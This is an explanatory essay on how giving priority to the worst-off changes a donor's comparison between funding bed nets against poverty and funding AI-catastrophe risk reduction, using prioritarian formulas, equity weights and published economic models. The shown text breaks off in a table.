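# Giving extra weight to the worst-off when comparing AI risk with global poverty

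## The comparison and the ways of weighting the worst-off

Many people believe that a benefit of a given size matters more when it goes to someone badly off. Philosophers and economists have formalized this belief in several ways, which lead to different conclusions in some cases, including the choice between relieving global poverty and reducing the risk that artificial intelligence (AI) causes a catastrophe. Some large donors fund both, so giving extra weight to the worst-off could in principle lead them to move money from one to the other.

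### One donor and two uses of the same sum

Suppose that a donor has $276 million to give. GiveWell's *Against Malaria Foundation* (2026) describes a grant of that size, which will buy 92 million insecticide-treated bed nets for the Democratic Republic of the Congo and help to distribute them. GiveWell, which evaluates charities, estimates that 8.4 percent of children there die before their fifth birthday and that malaria contributes to more than half of those deaths. It expects the grant to avert about 67,000 deaths, which works out to about $4,100 per death averted. The forecast is very uncertain. GiveWell's best guess is that the grant does 16 times as much good per dollar as its benchmark, and the middle half of its estimates runs from about 5 to 21 times.

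The philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving (2026) supplied $212 million of the sum as part of its largest grant ever. It also funds work on AI. According to Research Connect's *Coefficient Giving Navigating Transformative AI Fund*, that money goes to technical research on making advanced systems controllable, policy work and building up the field. The effects of such grants are much harder to count than deaths from malaria. EA Funds, which is launching its own fund for early-stage AI projects, expects most of its grants to return little or nothing and a few to do well enough to justify the rest.

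A donor who counts only people alive now, and counts every death alike, can still estimate a rough break-even point. The AI work matches the nets if it lowers the chance of human extinction by about 1 in 120,000, because 67,000 is about that fraction of the world's 8 billion people. Nobody knows whether $276 million would buy such a reduction. Giving extra weight to the worst-off doesn't change that uncertainty, but it affects how much each death, and each improvement in a life, counts on either side.

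Extreme poverty means living on less than $3 a day (in 2021 dollars, adjusted for what money buys in each country). The World Bank's *Poverty, Prosperity, and Planet Report* (2026) puts 811 million people, about 1 in 10, below that line in 2026. People at this level often cannot meet basic needs such as food and shelter (Mahler, *Extreme Poverty*, 2026). Older headcounts are not comparable because the World Bank raised the line from $2.15 to $3 in June 2025, which added 125 million people to its estimate without anybody becoming poorer (Our World in Data, *$3 a day*, 2025).

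People take AI catastrophe seriously in 2026 partly because the warnings now come from inside the field. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who sees "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. These opinions do not measure the risk, and *A Look at AI Doomsday Scenarios That Researchers Say Could Put Humanity* (Associated Press, 2026) describes a heated debate over how plausible the scenarios are.

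### Four outcomes of advanced AI

"AI catastrophe" covers events that harm different people in different ways, and AI could also succeed in more than one way, so four outcomes need separate names.

- Extinction: everyone dies.
- Bad survival: people live on under a misaligned AI system (one whose goals are not those its makers intended) or under a repressive regime that AI keeps in power.
- Concentrated success: AI works as intended and creates great wealth, but the gains stay with a few.
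- Shared success: AI works as intended and most people, the poor among them, gain a good deal.

Philosophers use "existential catastrophe" to mean extinction or any other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects, including permanent forms of bad survival.

Extinction cuts short the lives of rich and poor alike and prevents all later lives. Bad survival could leave people worse off than anyone is today, and for a very long time, so it matters a great deal to anyone who cares most about the lowest levels of well-being. Concentrated success raises the total while doing little for those at the bottom. A donor who looks only at totals may welcome it almost as much as shared success, but one who gives priority to the badly off will not. Donors can also try to influence directly how the gains are divided. Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026) describes a call through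 which Coefficient Giving expects to spend $10–30 million on making AI improve health and well-being, with particular attention to low- and middle-income countries.

### Four views and one table

All the views below compare outcomes by people's well-being, meaning how well each person's life goes for that person. Unless stated otherwise, well-being covers the whole life.

Utilitarianism ranks outcomes by the sum of well-being, regardless of who gets it. Prioritarianism is the view that a benefit of a given size matters more the worse off its recipient is in absolute terms. Egalitarianism here means the view that it is in itself bad if some people are worse off than others through no choice or fault of their own. Most egalitarians also care about total well-being. Maximin is the rule to make the worst case as good as possible. The worst case may be the worst-off person or the worst possible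 outcome of a risky choice, and someone can accept the rule for people but reject it for risks. In the table, maximin applies to the worst-off person.

The numbers are invented, and none of the three people is responsible for being better or worse off. The prioritarian adds up the square root of each person's well-being. The egalitarian subtracts half the gap between the best-off and worst-off person from total well-being. Bold type marks the option each view ranks highest.

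| Outcome | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Utilitarian: total | Prioritarian: sum of square roots | Egalitarian: total less half the gap | Maximin: lowest level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 4 | 36 | 169 | **209** | 21 | 126.5 | 4 |
| X | 16 | 36 | 144 | 196 | **22** | 132 | 16 |
| Y | 25 | 64 | 64 | 153 | 21 | **133.5** | 25 |
| Z | 36 | 36 | 49 | 121 | 19 | 114.5 | **36** |

Moving from W to X takes 25 units from Person 3 and gives 12 to Person 1. A utilitarian counts this as a net loss of 13, while a prioritarian counts it as an improvement, because a unit matters more the worse off the person who receives it. An egalitarian prefers Y, accepting a smaller total to shrink the gap from 128 to 39. An egalitarian who cared only about equality would choose Z, which has the smallest gap. Any egalitarian has to answer the levelling-down objection, that it is in no way good to make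 the better-off worse off when nobody gains.

Maximin leads to Z for another reason: the lowest level there is 36. Compared with X, it gives up 75 units of total well-being to raise that level by 20, and it would give up any amount. (A refinement, leximin, breaks ties by looking at the second-worst-off person, then the third, and so on.)

The prioritarian and egalitarian results depend on the weights chosen, whereas utilitarianism and maximin have no adjustable weight. A prioritarian who gave more weight to the worst-off might prefer Y to X, and an egalitarian who minded the gap less would prefer X instead.

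### The prioritarian formula

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* (2025) gives the standard definition. Write w₁, w₂ and so on up to w_N for the well-being of each of N people. The value of an outcome is then

g(w₁) + g(w₂) + … + g(w_N),

where g is strictly increasing and strictly concave. "Increasing" means that more well-being for anyone always makes the outcome better. "Concave" means that the curve of g bends over as it rises, so that each further unit adds less than the one before. Stefánsson (2021), in *Should welfare equality be a global priority?*, explains this in steps of 20 units: going from 0 to 20 adds a good deal of moral value, going from 20 to 40 adds less, and going from 40 to 60 less again. If g is the square root, the three steps add about 4.5, 1.9 and 1.4. Utilitarianism is what remains when g is a straight line.

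Prioritarianism is therefore a family of views, one for each g, and a good deal depends on how sharply the curve bends. A common choice, named after the economist Anthony Atkinson, is

g(w) = w^(1−γ) / (1−γ),

with the logarithm of w in its place when γ (gamma) is exactly 1. An extra unit for a person at level w then gets a weight of 1 divided by w^γ. At γ = 0 everyone's units count the same. The square root in the table corresponds to γ = ½, at which a unit for someone at level 25 counts twice as much as a unit for someone at level 100. At γ = 2 it counts sixteen times as much.

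A case from the philosopher Thomas Nagel gives a rough sense of how large γ should be. Derek Parfit discussed it in the 1991 lecture that brought prioritarianism to wide attention. A parent must choose between a city, where a sick child can get treatment, and a suburb, where a healthy child would do better. In Parfit's figures, the city gives the healthy child 20 and the sick child 10, and the suburb gives them 25 and 9. The suburb has the higher total, 34 against 30, but many people feel that the parent should choose the city, and prioritarians cite the case in their favour. However, a mild priority weight is not enough to favour the city. On Atkinson's formula, the suburb still ranks higher at γ = ½ and at γ = 1, and the city ranks higher only once γ reaches about 1.9.

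Very high values of γ also have implausible implications. Stefánsson, drawing on results he proved with Jake Nebel, asks whether it is better for two people to have £20,000 a year each than for one to have £20,200 and the other £19,820, if well-being is proportional to income. Equality costs only £20 in total here, and many people would think it worth that. On Atkinson's formula, though, that preference requires a γ above 11, at which a 7 percent loss of well-being to half the population outweighs any gain to the other half, even an infinite one. To avoid this implication, which hardly anyone accepts, a prioritarian has to settle for a much lower γ, and so ends up close to utilitarianism wherever the differences in well-being are small. The view still gives much more weight to the worse-off where the differences are large, as they are when a donor compares people in extreme poverty with people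 in rich countries.

Prioritarians and egalitarians often recommend the same action, and their views are easy to confuse. Parfit compared the badly off to people at high altitude, who would find it just as hard to breathe if nobody lived lower down. A prioritarian likewise considers each person's absolute level, whereas an egalitarian considers how people's levels compare, so people unaffected by a choice can still change how it ranks.

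The *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* article gives an example in which the well-being of the worst-off person has a weight of three, the middle person two and the best-off person one. (These weights always produce the same ranking as the egalitarian column in the table above.) A policy raises Able from 50 to 54 and lowers Baker from 100 to 90, while a third man, Rick, lives far away and is unaffected. If Rick is at 70, the policy is an improvement, with a score of 392 against 390. If Rick is at 10, it makes things worse, with a score of 228 against 230. For a prioritarian, Rick's level cannot affect whether the policy is an improvement. Unaffected people like Rick might be long dead or not yet born, so this difference between rank weighting and prioritarianism matters more in a comparison that reaches into the far future than in ordinary policy.

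### Diminishing marginal utility and priority

An extra dollar adds less to the well-being of a rich person than to that of a poor one. Economists call this diminishing marginal utility, and utilitarians accept it too. If every doubling of income adds the same amount to well-being, a dollar does fifty times as much good for someone who lives on $3 a day as for someone who lives on $150. A utilitarian donor will therefore give the money to the poorer person, even without any special concern for the badly off.

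Priority is a further weight, applied to well-being after the donor has converted dollars into it. Suppose the poorer person is at 25 on the table's scale and the richer person is at 100. With γ = ½, the priority weight is 2, so a dollar to the poorer person counts 100 times as much as a dollar to the richer person, instead of 50 times. With γ = 2, it counts 800 times as much. Cost-benefit analysts sometimes multiply dollars to the poor by a single "equity weight", and a reader then has to work out whether it reflects diminishing marginal utility alone or priority as well.

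The distinction matters for the choice between nets and AI because GiveWell's estimate for the nets is largely a number of deaths averted, and the harm of extinction also includes deaths. Diminishing marginal utility, which is about money, gives a strong reason to hand cash to the poor, but by itself it gives no reason to count a poor child's death for more than a rich child's. Counting it for more requires giving priority to the worst-off, or some other moral ground.

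### Who the worst-off are

A donor who has settled on a weight must still decide whom to apply it to. One option is the poorest people alive today, the 811 million below the World Bank's line. Another is the people who die youngest, because prioritarians usually measure well-being over a whole life, and on that measure a child of rich parents who dies at two may be worse off than a poor farmer who reaches sixty. In the Congo the two groups overlap, since the children whom malaria kills are mostly poor, so the nets do well under either option. Cash for poor adults looks better if the extra weight goes to the poorest than if it goes to those who die youngest.

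A donor may also include future generations when looking for the worst-off. Mahler calculates that the number of extremely poor people will grow by more than 600 million by 2050 if countries stay on their current paths, so many of the poorest people of this century are not yet born. People in a bad-survival outcome could be even worse off. If they count among the worst-off, work on AI risk can have the same priority that the nets seemed to have, discounted for the chance that the outcome never happens.

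The formula above compares only outcomes in which the same people exist. Extinction this decade would shorten the lives of people who exist either way, and the formula applies to that loss. But extinction would also prevent later generations from existing, and ranking outcomes in which different people exist requires an additional principle about the value of adding lives. Some writers also include animals among those who may be worst-off.

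## Equity weights and diminishing returns in cost-effectiveness models

Funders who compare bed nets with cash transfers, or either with AI safety, often use a cost-effectiveness model, which estimates how much good each option does per dollar. Such a model can give extra weight to the worst-off through one or two formulas, and the numbers chosen for them can change a result a hundredfold. The same formulas affect how much a society should pay to avoid an AI catastrophe.

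### From dollars to moral value

*Prioritarianism and Climate Change* (Adler and Treich, 2015) sets out the calculation for climate policy, and it works the same way for aid. The analyst first estimates each person's consumption (roughly, what the person spends on goods and services) under each option. A utility function then converts consumption into well-being. A fuller model also includes the effects of health, leisure and social relations. A prioritarian then applies the concave function g to each person's well-being, a step that a utilitarian skips. Finally, the analyst adds up the results for everyone under each option and compares the sums.

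Most models use an isoelastic utility function:

u(c) = c^(1−η) / (1−η),

with the logarithm of c in its place when η (eta) is exactly 1. This is the same curve as Atkinson's g, except that it starts from consumption, whereas g starts from well-being. One extra dollar for a person who consumes c adds c^(−η) to well-being, so a higher η means that the value of a dollar falls faster as people get richer.

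If one person lives on $800 a year and another on $80,000, the second consumes 100 times as much, so an extra dollar does 100^η times as much good for the first. That is 100 times as much at η = 1, 1,000 times at η = 1.5 and 10,000 times at η = 2.

At η = 1, doubling a person's consumption adds the same amount of well-being whether they start at $800 or $80,000. When η is above 1, doubling adds more well-being for the poorer person, 10 times as much at η = 1.5 and 100 times as much at η = 2.

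### What charities and governments use

GiveWell measures value in units of doubling one person's consumption for one year, which amounts to assuming η = 1. Averting a newborn's death is worth 84 of these units. The value rises to 134 units for a child aged five to nine, then falls gradually with age to 12 units.

These values come partly from poor people. IDinsight's *Measuring peoples preferences as a case study in shifting power* describes a survey that asked 1,820 people on low incomes in Ghana and Kenya how they would trade lives saved in their communities against cash. They valued averting a death more highly, relative to extra consumption, than GiveWell's staff had, and they gave priority to the lives of young children. GiveWell combined the survey with its other work and set the basic value of averting a death at 100 times that of doubling one person's consumption for a year.

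At that ratio and a cost of about $4,100 per death averted, the Congo nets produce one unit for every $41. Doubling the consumption of someone who lives on $800 costs $800, before any delivery costs or lasting effects, so the nets do about 20 times as much good per dollar as cash. (GiveWell's own figure of 16 times its benchmark includes many other adjustments.) Ligon and Woolley (2022), in *GiveWell's Moral Weights Underweight the Value of Transfers to the Poor*, object to the logarithmic utility function, and if they are right, the nets' advantage over cash is smaller.

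Coefficient Giving also adopted logarithmic utility, in a framework it published under its former name, Open Philanthropy. *Technical updates to our global health and wellbeing cause* sets the value of a disability-adjusted life year (DALY), or one lost year of healthy life, at two natural-log units of income, or $100,000. These values match for someone who earns $50,000, for whom one log unit is worth about $50,000. The framework set a funding bar of roughly 1,000x, meaning a dollar should do as much good as $1,000 given to a person at that income. Giving cash to someone who earns $800 scores only about 62x, so a grant has to do considerably more good than cash to meet the bar.

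Governments have used somewhat higher values of η. The 2022 edition of the UK Treasury's Green Book, its guide to appraising public spending, used 1.3 to weight gains to richer and poorer households. In November 2023, the US Office of Management and Budget revised Circular A-4, its guide to analysing regulations, to let agencies weight costs and benefits by income, with η at 1.4. President Trump ordered the revision withdrawn in January 2025 and brought back the 2003 version, which has no such weights.

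| η | An extra dollar at $800 compared with one at $80,000 | A doubling at $800 compared with one at $80,000 | Used by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 times | the same | GiveWell, Coefficient Giving |
| 1.3 | about 400 times | about 4 times | UK Green Book (2022) |
| 1.4 | about 630 times | about 6 times | US Circular A-4 (2023, withdrawn 2025) |
| 1.5 | 1,000 times | 10 times | |
| 2 | 10,000 times | 100 times | |

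None of these bodies designed its weights for comparing aid with the risk of extinction. Rethink Priorities, a research organization, built a cross-cause cost-effectiveness model for that purpose in 2023. It simulates projects in global health, animal welfare and existential risk and reports the results in DALYs averted per $1,000. A DALY averted counts the same whoever benefits, so a donor who wants a priority weight has to add it outside the model, using separate information about how well off the recipients are. The organization's Moral Parliament tool (2024) lets users divide influence among rival moral views, so concern for the worst-off can enter as a share of the votes rather than as a multiplier on well-being.

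### Counting poverty twice

A donor who starts from a figure such as GiveWell's can easily count poverty twice. Suppose a charity reports that its cash grants are worth 100 times as much per dollar as spending on people in rich countries. This figure is based on logarithmic utility, so it already values a dollar 100 times as much because the recipients are 100 times poorer. If the donor believes that the poor deserve extra weight and multiplies by 100 again, a dollar to the recipients counts 10,000 times as much as a dollar to the rich, as if η were 2. There may be good grounds for an η of 2, but this donor has reached it by accident.

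A prioritarian may still add a weight after the logarithm, but must base it on the gap in well-being, which is much smaller than the gap in income. The prioritarian must also decide where zero well-being lies, which a utilitarian can avoid, because the Atkinson formula, as Adler and Treich point out, needs a well-being scale with a meaningful zero. Suppose that well-being is the logarithm of consumption, with zero at $400 a year, and that people's incomes stay the same all their lives. The person on $80,000 then has 7.6 times the well-being of the person on $800, and at γ = 1 a dollar to the poorer one counts about 760 times as much. If zero is at $200 instead, the well-being ratio is only 4.3 and the dollar counts about 430 times as much. Both results are far below 10,000.

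The mistake is worse with bed nets, because applying an income weight to the total benefit would also multiply the value of the deaths averted, when the weight is meant for dollars.

### Why diminishing returns favour survival

The diminishing returns that make cash so valuable to the poor also make further wealth worth little to the rich. A society that already lives well would gain only modestly from becoming ten times richer, but it would lose everything in an extinction. A higher η therefore strengthens the case for both cash transfers and caution about AI.

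In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones puts numbers on the second effect. He supposes that advanced AI raises consumption by 10 percent a year and that each year of using it carries a 1 percent chance of killing everyone, though he describes the risk figures as completely made up. In the United States, a year of life is worth about $250,000, or six times average consumption of about $40,000, and that multiple rises as people get richer. In his model, the best policy is to keep running the AI until a year of life is worth 10 times consumption, which is the ratio of the growth rate to the yearly risk.

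How long that takes depends on η, which Jones calls γ. At η = 1 it takes 40 years, with a 1-in-3 chance of extinction, and people end up 55 times richer if they survive. At η = 2 the best policy is to stop after four and a half years, with consumption up 57 percent and a total extinction risk of 4 percent. If the yearly risk is 2 percent instead of 1, the target multiple is 5. Americans have already passed that, so the AI should not run at all for any value of η that Jones tried.

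In a second model, all the risk comes at the moment of adoption, and the economy grows by 2 percent a year without AI. Jones asks how large the risk can be before adoption becomes a mistake.

| η | AI brings 10 percent growth | AI brings infinite consumption at once | 10 percent growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

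When η = 2, even infinite consumption justifies only a small risk of extinction, because utility has an upper limit. Jones uses the utility function 7 − 1/c, where average American consumption today is 1. The constant 7 makes being alive better than being dead, which counts as zero. Utility is therefore 6 today and cannot rise above 7, however rich people become. A society with no other prospect of growth would accept at most a 1-in-7 chance of extinction to gain that last unit. After discounting, ordinary growth would deliver half of the gain anyway, so the maximum acceptable risk falls to 1 in 14, or 7.1 percent.

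In Jones's model, the acceptable risk at η = 2 rises to 29 percent if AI halves the death rate, because extra years of life do not have diminishing returns as extra dollars do. With a very low discount rate, it exceeds 90 percent. The model can therefore support substantial risk-taking even at a high η if AI produces medical advances on that scale.

Jones also remarks that people in the poorest countries would accept larger gambles, since extra consumption is worth so much to them. His formula gives no sensible estimate of how much larger. At η = 2, utility is negative for anyone who consumes less than about $5,700 a year, a seventh of the American average. Taken literally, this would imply that most of the world's poor would be better off dead. Jones fitted the curve to Americans and does not use it this way, but a donor who compares AI risk with global poverty needs a different curve, one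 that gives sensible values for both rich and poor people.

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, avoid that problem by setting utility to zero at the consumption a person needs to survive. In their main case, η is 1.5, the discount rate is 3 percent and AI brings growth of 30 percent a year. A planner acting for everyone should accept an immediate risk of extinction only if it is below 0.28 percent. The limit rises to 45 percent at η = 1 and falls to about 1 in 87,000 at η = 2.

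The results for η above 1 are strict largely because of the consumption level at which the model sets utility to zero. The published figures imply that today's consumption is about 47,000 times the subsistence level, which is hard to believe. At 50 times subsistence, the same equations give a limit of about 9 percent in the main case, instead of 0.28 percent. A higher η still means much more caution, but the very small numbers should not carry much weight.

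### Disagreement about η

Nobody has measured η directly, and estimates vary with the kind of evidence used. Growiec and Prettner rely on studies of how people handle financial risk and spread their spending over time, most of which put η above 1. In *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"* (2025), Danial Lashkari of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York looks instead at how the value people place on their own lives changes with income. On Jones's assumptions, a 1 percent rise in income should raise that value by η percent plus about a sixth of a percent. Studies usually find a rise of between 0.5 and 1 percent, which implies an η of only 0.3 to 0.8. With η in that range, utility has no upper limit, and a large enough gain in consumption could justify almost any risk short of certain extinction.

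These models use one number, η, to describe how people trade money now against money later, how they trade money against the risk of death, and how much more a dollar does for a poor person than for a rich one. Growiec and Prettner concede that people's willingness to trade money over time need not match humanity's willingness to risk extinction. A donor who chooses η = 2 out of concern for the poor should therefore be wary of using the same figure to work out how much AI risk is acceptable. Keeping the priority weight separate from η helps, because the donor can then give the worst-off much more weight without changing the estimate of how much anyone benefits from money. The priority weight still favours survival over growth when the growth goes to people who are already well off.

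### How much a rich society should pay

Jones's second paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), takes the development of AI as given and considers what to spend on making it safer. It builds on the value of about $10 million that US agencies place on a life when they set safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's output per head. Jones's baseline is a 1 percent risk of extinction that arrives after ten years. He assumes that spending can remove at most half of this risk, and that spending a full year's gross domestic product (GDP) would remove a quarter of it. He sets η at 2 and gives no weight to future generations.

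The best policy on these assumptions is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for the decade, which cuts the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. Giving weight to one future generation as large as the present one raises the optimal spending to 29.5 percent. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with other values for the size of the risk, the value of life and the effectiveness of spending. The optimal spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. Spending at least 1 percent was best in 65 percent of the runs, and spending nothing was best in 33 percent, because the risk was tiny or the money did too little to reduce it. Jones told Gilson (2026) that the right number is "way bigger than anything we're spending now". One percent of US GDP is more than $310 billion a year.

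These figures look too high, and the reason seems to be an accounting slip. Jones values eliminating the removable half of the risk at about 60 percent of one year's GDP, but his baseline has people spend 15.8 percent of GDP a year for ten years, or about 1.6 years' GDP in total, to remove only two-thirds of that half. His equation compares the benefit with one year of spending instead of ten. When the cost is counted in every year, the best amount to spend in the baseline case is zero, and spending is worthwhile only if the risk exceeds about 2.4 percent.

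Jones's general conclusion can still hold after this correction if the risk is larger than he assumed. At a risk of 10 percent, the corrected equation again gives 15.8 percent of GDP, and at 5 percent it gives 8.3 percent. In the survey of AI researchers that Jones cites, the median estimate of existential risk was 5 or 10 percent, depending on how the question was worded. A society that believed those estimates would have reason to spend heavily even if it cared only about people now alive.

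Growiec and Prettner reach much larger sums. They calculate that at η = 1, people should be willing to give up 87.5 percent of their consumption every year, forever, to avoid a 10 percent chance of immediate extinction. They assume that the risk is removed completely and that growth will be explosive if humanity survives, so the result is an upper limit on what safety could be worth, not an estimate of what a funder's next million dollars would achieve.

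A rich society that spends more on AI safety gives up some of its own consumption, which is worth little at the margin, so almost anything that saves lives at a reasonable price is a better use of the money. A donor with a fixed budget has to give up bed nets instead. Jones's baseline implies that $276 million would lower the chance of extinction by about 1 in 32 million, but it would have to lower it by about 1 in 120,000 to match the nets. His effectiveness figure is a guess about spending on an enormous scale, and the first few hundred million dollars might do far better. Americans may still have good reason to consume less and spend more on AI safety, even if a donor may have better reason to buy nets.

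### Success rates and the division of the gains

The weakest estimate in all these models is the chance that the spending works. GiveWell can check its estimates for bed nets against data on child deaths and malaria cases. For AI safety, Jones assumes that spending a year's GDP would remove between 0 and 99 percent of the removable risk, with every value equally likely. Lashkari doubts that this spending can be chosen separately from the pace of AI development, since most proposals for reducing the risk would also affect that pace. He suggests that a planner who doesn't know the probabilities might prepare for the worst plausible ones instead of averaging over them. Giving extra weight to the worst-off doesn't resolve this uncertainty, because a project that has no effect on the risk has zero benefit under any weight.

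Jones's models also contain only two outcomes, one in which everybody dies and one in which everybody lives and gets richer together. This leaves out most of what could happen short of extinction. Lashkari mentions mass unemployment and the concentration of economic and political power, either of which could leave a great many people badly off without killing anyone.

That last assumption matters a good deal to a donor who cares about the worst-off. In a world of two people, one might consume $800 a year and the other $80,000. If AI doubles only the richer person's consumption, the average rises from $40,400 to $80,400. If it doubles both, the average rises to $80,800. A model that follows one average person treats these outcomes as nearly identical. If we instead add up each person's well-being, the shared gain is worth twice as much as the concentrated one at η = 1 and 101 times as much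 at η = 2, even before any priority weight.

Growiec and Prettner include a term for inequality in their formula but drop it from their calculations, noting that this probably understates the harm from a misaligned AI. Dropping the term also means they don't account for who would receive the abundance that is their main promise.

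## Counting the poor among the dead in an AI catastrophe

AI risk is a problem for the poor as well as the rich, because human extinction would kill all 811 million people in extreme poverty along with everyone else. A child whom a bed net saves from malaria this year would gain only nine years of life if humanity went extinct in 2035. A donor who gives priority to the worst-off therefore has a reason to care about AI risk, even if that donor gives no weight to future generations. The strength of that reason depends on how many lives the money is likely to save and how much more weight a poor person's death gets than anyone else's.

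### Catastrophe prevention as ordinary life-saving

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley argue for prevention without relying on the value of future generations. They think the usual longtermist argument, that it would be an overwhelming loss for future generations never to exist, demands too much. It implies that governments should impose extreme sacrifices on living people for tiny reductions in risk, a policy they think no democratic government could sustain. They instead propose the cost-benefit test that US agencies already apply to road safety and pollution, under which a policy passes if it saves lives for less than people would pay to avoid the risk.

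Shulman and Thornley take most of their risk estimates from the philosopher Toby Ord. He puts the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at 10 percent from AI and 3 percent from engineered pandemics, and the chance of a full-scale nuclear war in the same period at 5 percent. The chance of at least one of these is about 17 percent, or 1.85 percent per decade if the risk is constant. Shulman and Thornley define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people, out of a world population of just under 9 billion. An American's chance of dying in one over the next decade is then about 1 percent, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

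Shulman and Thornley project that a suite of precautions would cost the US government less than $400 billion over the decade and lower the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points, saving 181,500 American lives in expectation. The Department of Transportation values a life at $11.8 million, with a range that starts at about $7 million. At the lowest value, the benefit is $1.27 trillion, or $646 billion after discounting at 7 percent a year. About 80 percent of the discounted benefit, $517 billion, goes to Americans already alive, and that alone exceeds the cost. Shulman and Thornley consider a reduction of 0.5 points more realistic. With that reduction, a value of $11.8 million per life and a 3 percent discount rate, the benefits are over 20 times the cost.

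Unlike Jones's baseline, this calculation compares the whole cost with the whole benefit, and the arithmetic is correct. Its inputs are much less reliable. The 0.1-point figure is a judgment that nobody can check, and a constant risk per decade will be too low if AI is most dangerous in the next few years. Also, of the roughly $320 billion that Shulman and Thornley itemize, at most $10 billion is for AI safety and governance, while about $300 billion is for preventing pandemics.

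The test also counts only American lives, though Shulman and Thornley note that saving foreigners is a further reason to act. If we count everybody, a 0.1-percentage-point reduction in the chance of a catastrophe that kills 5 billion people saves 5 million lives in expectation, at $80,000 each. With a reduction of 0.5 points, the cost falls to $16,000 per life. Both costs are low by the standards of US regulation, but higher than that of the Congo nets, at about $4,100 per death averted.

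The AI part of the suite may do more per dollar than the whole. To match the nets, $10 billion would have to lower the chance of extinction by about 1 in 3,300, or 0.03 percentage points. That is less than a third of the reduction Shulman and Thornley conservatively expect from the whole suite, so it isn't absurd to hope for, but their calculation doesn't show that AI spending would achieve it.

Other calculations support heavy spending but don't settle what a donor should do. Jones notes that the United States lost nearly 4 percent of GDP in responding to Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3 percent, though he doesn't claim that this was the best response. Growiec and Prettner find that their planner would give up at least 10 percent of consumption every year even at the lowest risk estimates among AI experts. But that planner counts the welfare of people over an endless future,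 so the figure is not strictly about present lives.

### When AI comes first only because of future people

Suppose that spending $100 million a year for 30 years would cut the risk of extinction from 10 percent to 9.9 percent. Counting only the 8 billion people alive today, the $3 billion would save 8 million lives in expectation, at $375 each. AI safety would then be about 11 times as cost-effective as the nets.

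This advantage is easily lost. The first grants in a field tend to go to the best opportunities, so a donor who gives after billions of dollars have been spent may achieve a tenth or a hundredth as much with the same money. The cost per life then rises to $3,750 or $37,500. If the catastrophe would come late in the century, many of its victims are also not yet born, and those alive today would be old and have fewer years to lose. The estimate of 8 million lives would then be too high for anyone who counts only present people.

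So the comparison could go either way. Someone who is confident that AI risk should come well ahead of global health is probably relying at least partly on the value of future people. This doesn't require strong longtermism. If the loss of the future makes extinction ten times as bad as 8 billion deaths, that brings $3,750 per life back down to the equivalent of $375. But a donor who rejects even this much concern for the future shouldn't assume that AI risk still ranks higher.

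If we count only people alive today, the case for funding work on AI risk is strongest when the work is neglected and the danger is near, and weakest for the last million dollars given to a well-funded field.

### How far priority can shift the ranking

Now add extra weight for the poor. Suppose that a poor person's death counts *k* times as much as another person's, and that the poor make up a share *s* of the people an extinction would kill. The average victim then has a weight of

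ks + (1 − s).

Bed nets in poor countries save mostly poor people, so take the weight of each death they avert to be *k*. Compared with a donor who weights all deaths equally, the priority weight improves the standing of aid by a factor of

k / (ks + 1 − s).

About a tenth of humanity lives in extreme poverty. The United Nations' *No poverty* puts the count at 826 million, slightly higher than the World Bank's. If the poor share *s* is 0.1 and their weight *k* is 10, the average victim of extinction has a weight of 1.9. This raises the value of aid relative to preventing extinction by a factor of 10/1.9, or about 5.3.

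| Weight on a poor person's death | Average victim's weight, if a tenth are poor | Gain for aid, if a tenth are poor | Gain for aid, if 45 percent are poor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | none | none |
| 2 | 1.1 | 1.8 times | 1.4 times |
| 10 | 1.9 | 5.3 times | 2.0 times |
| 100 | 10.9 | 9.2 times | 2.2 times |
| Unlimited | no limit | approaches 10 times | approaches 2.2 times |

The factor never exceeds 1/s, which is 10 here, however large the weight. As the weight grows, the rich victims of an extinction count for less relative to the poor, until effectively only the deaths of the 811 million poor count. Those are still a tenth of all the deaths, and each has the same weight as a death from malaria.

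The last column uses a wider definition of poverty. The World Bank's *WBG Poverty and Inequality Update Fall 2025* (2025) counts 3.7 billion people below $8.30 a day, a line meant for upper-middle-income countries. These people make up about 45 percent of the victims, so giving all of them extra weight can do little more than double the value of aid relative to reducing AI risk.

In the example above, AI work at $375 per life was 11 times as cost-effective as the nets, and it stays slightly ahead however much extra weight the poor are given. At $3,750 per life the two are nearly level, so any weight above about 1.1 puts the nets first. At $37,500 the nets come first even without a weight. The break-even point for the $276 million grant rises from 1 in 120,000 without a weight to about 1 in 23,000 with a weight of 10, and it never goes above 1 in 12,000, however large the weight. Plausible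 guesses about what the money achieves differ by a factor of 100 or more, so they usually matter more than the weight.

The cap depends on the assumptions that everyone dies in the catastrophe, each death is an equal loss before weighting, and all the poor have the same weight. The last assumption is the easiest to challenge, because some people in extreme poverty are much worse off than others. If the weight rises gradually as people get worse off, the cap is 1 divided by the share of humanity at least as badly off as the aid's recipients. For a program that helps only the worst-off 1 percent, the cap is 100. A donor whose weights rise very steeply should therefore check carefully who receives the aid.

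### How a prioritarian values a death

The concave function g in the prioritarian formula already determines how bad each death is, so a prioritarian doesn't have to choose a weight like 10 arbitrarily. The moral loss from a death is g of the person's lifetime well-being if they survive, minus g of their lifetime well-being if they die now.

Suppose a rich person aged 40 has had 400 units of well-being so far and would reach 800 if they lived on. A poor person aged 20 has had 80 and would reach 240. Each function has its own scale, so the losses in the table are comparable only within a row.

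| Function | Loss if the rich person dies | Loss if the poor person dies | Worse death |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (γ = 0) | 400 | 160 | rich person's, 2.5 times |
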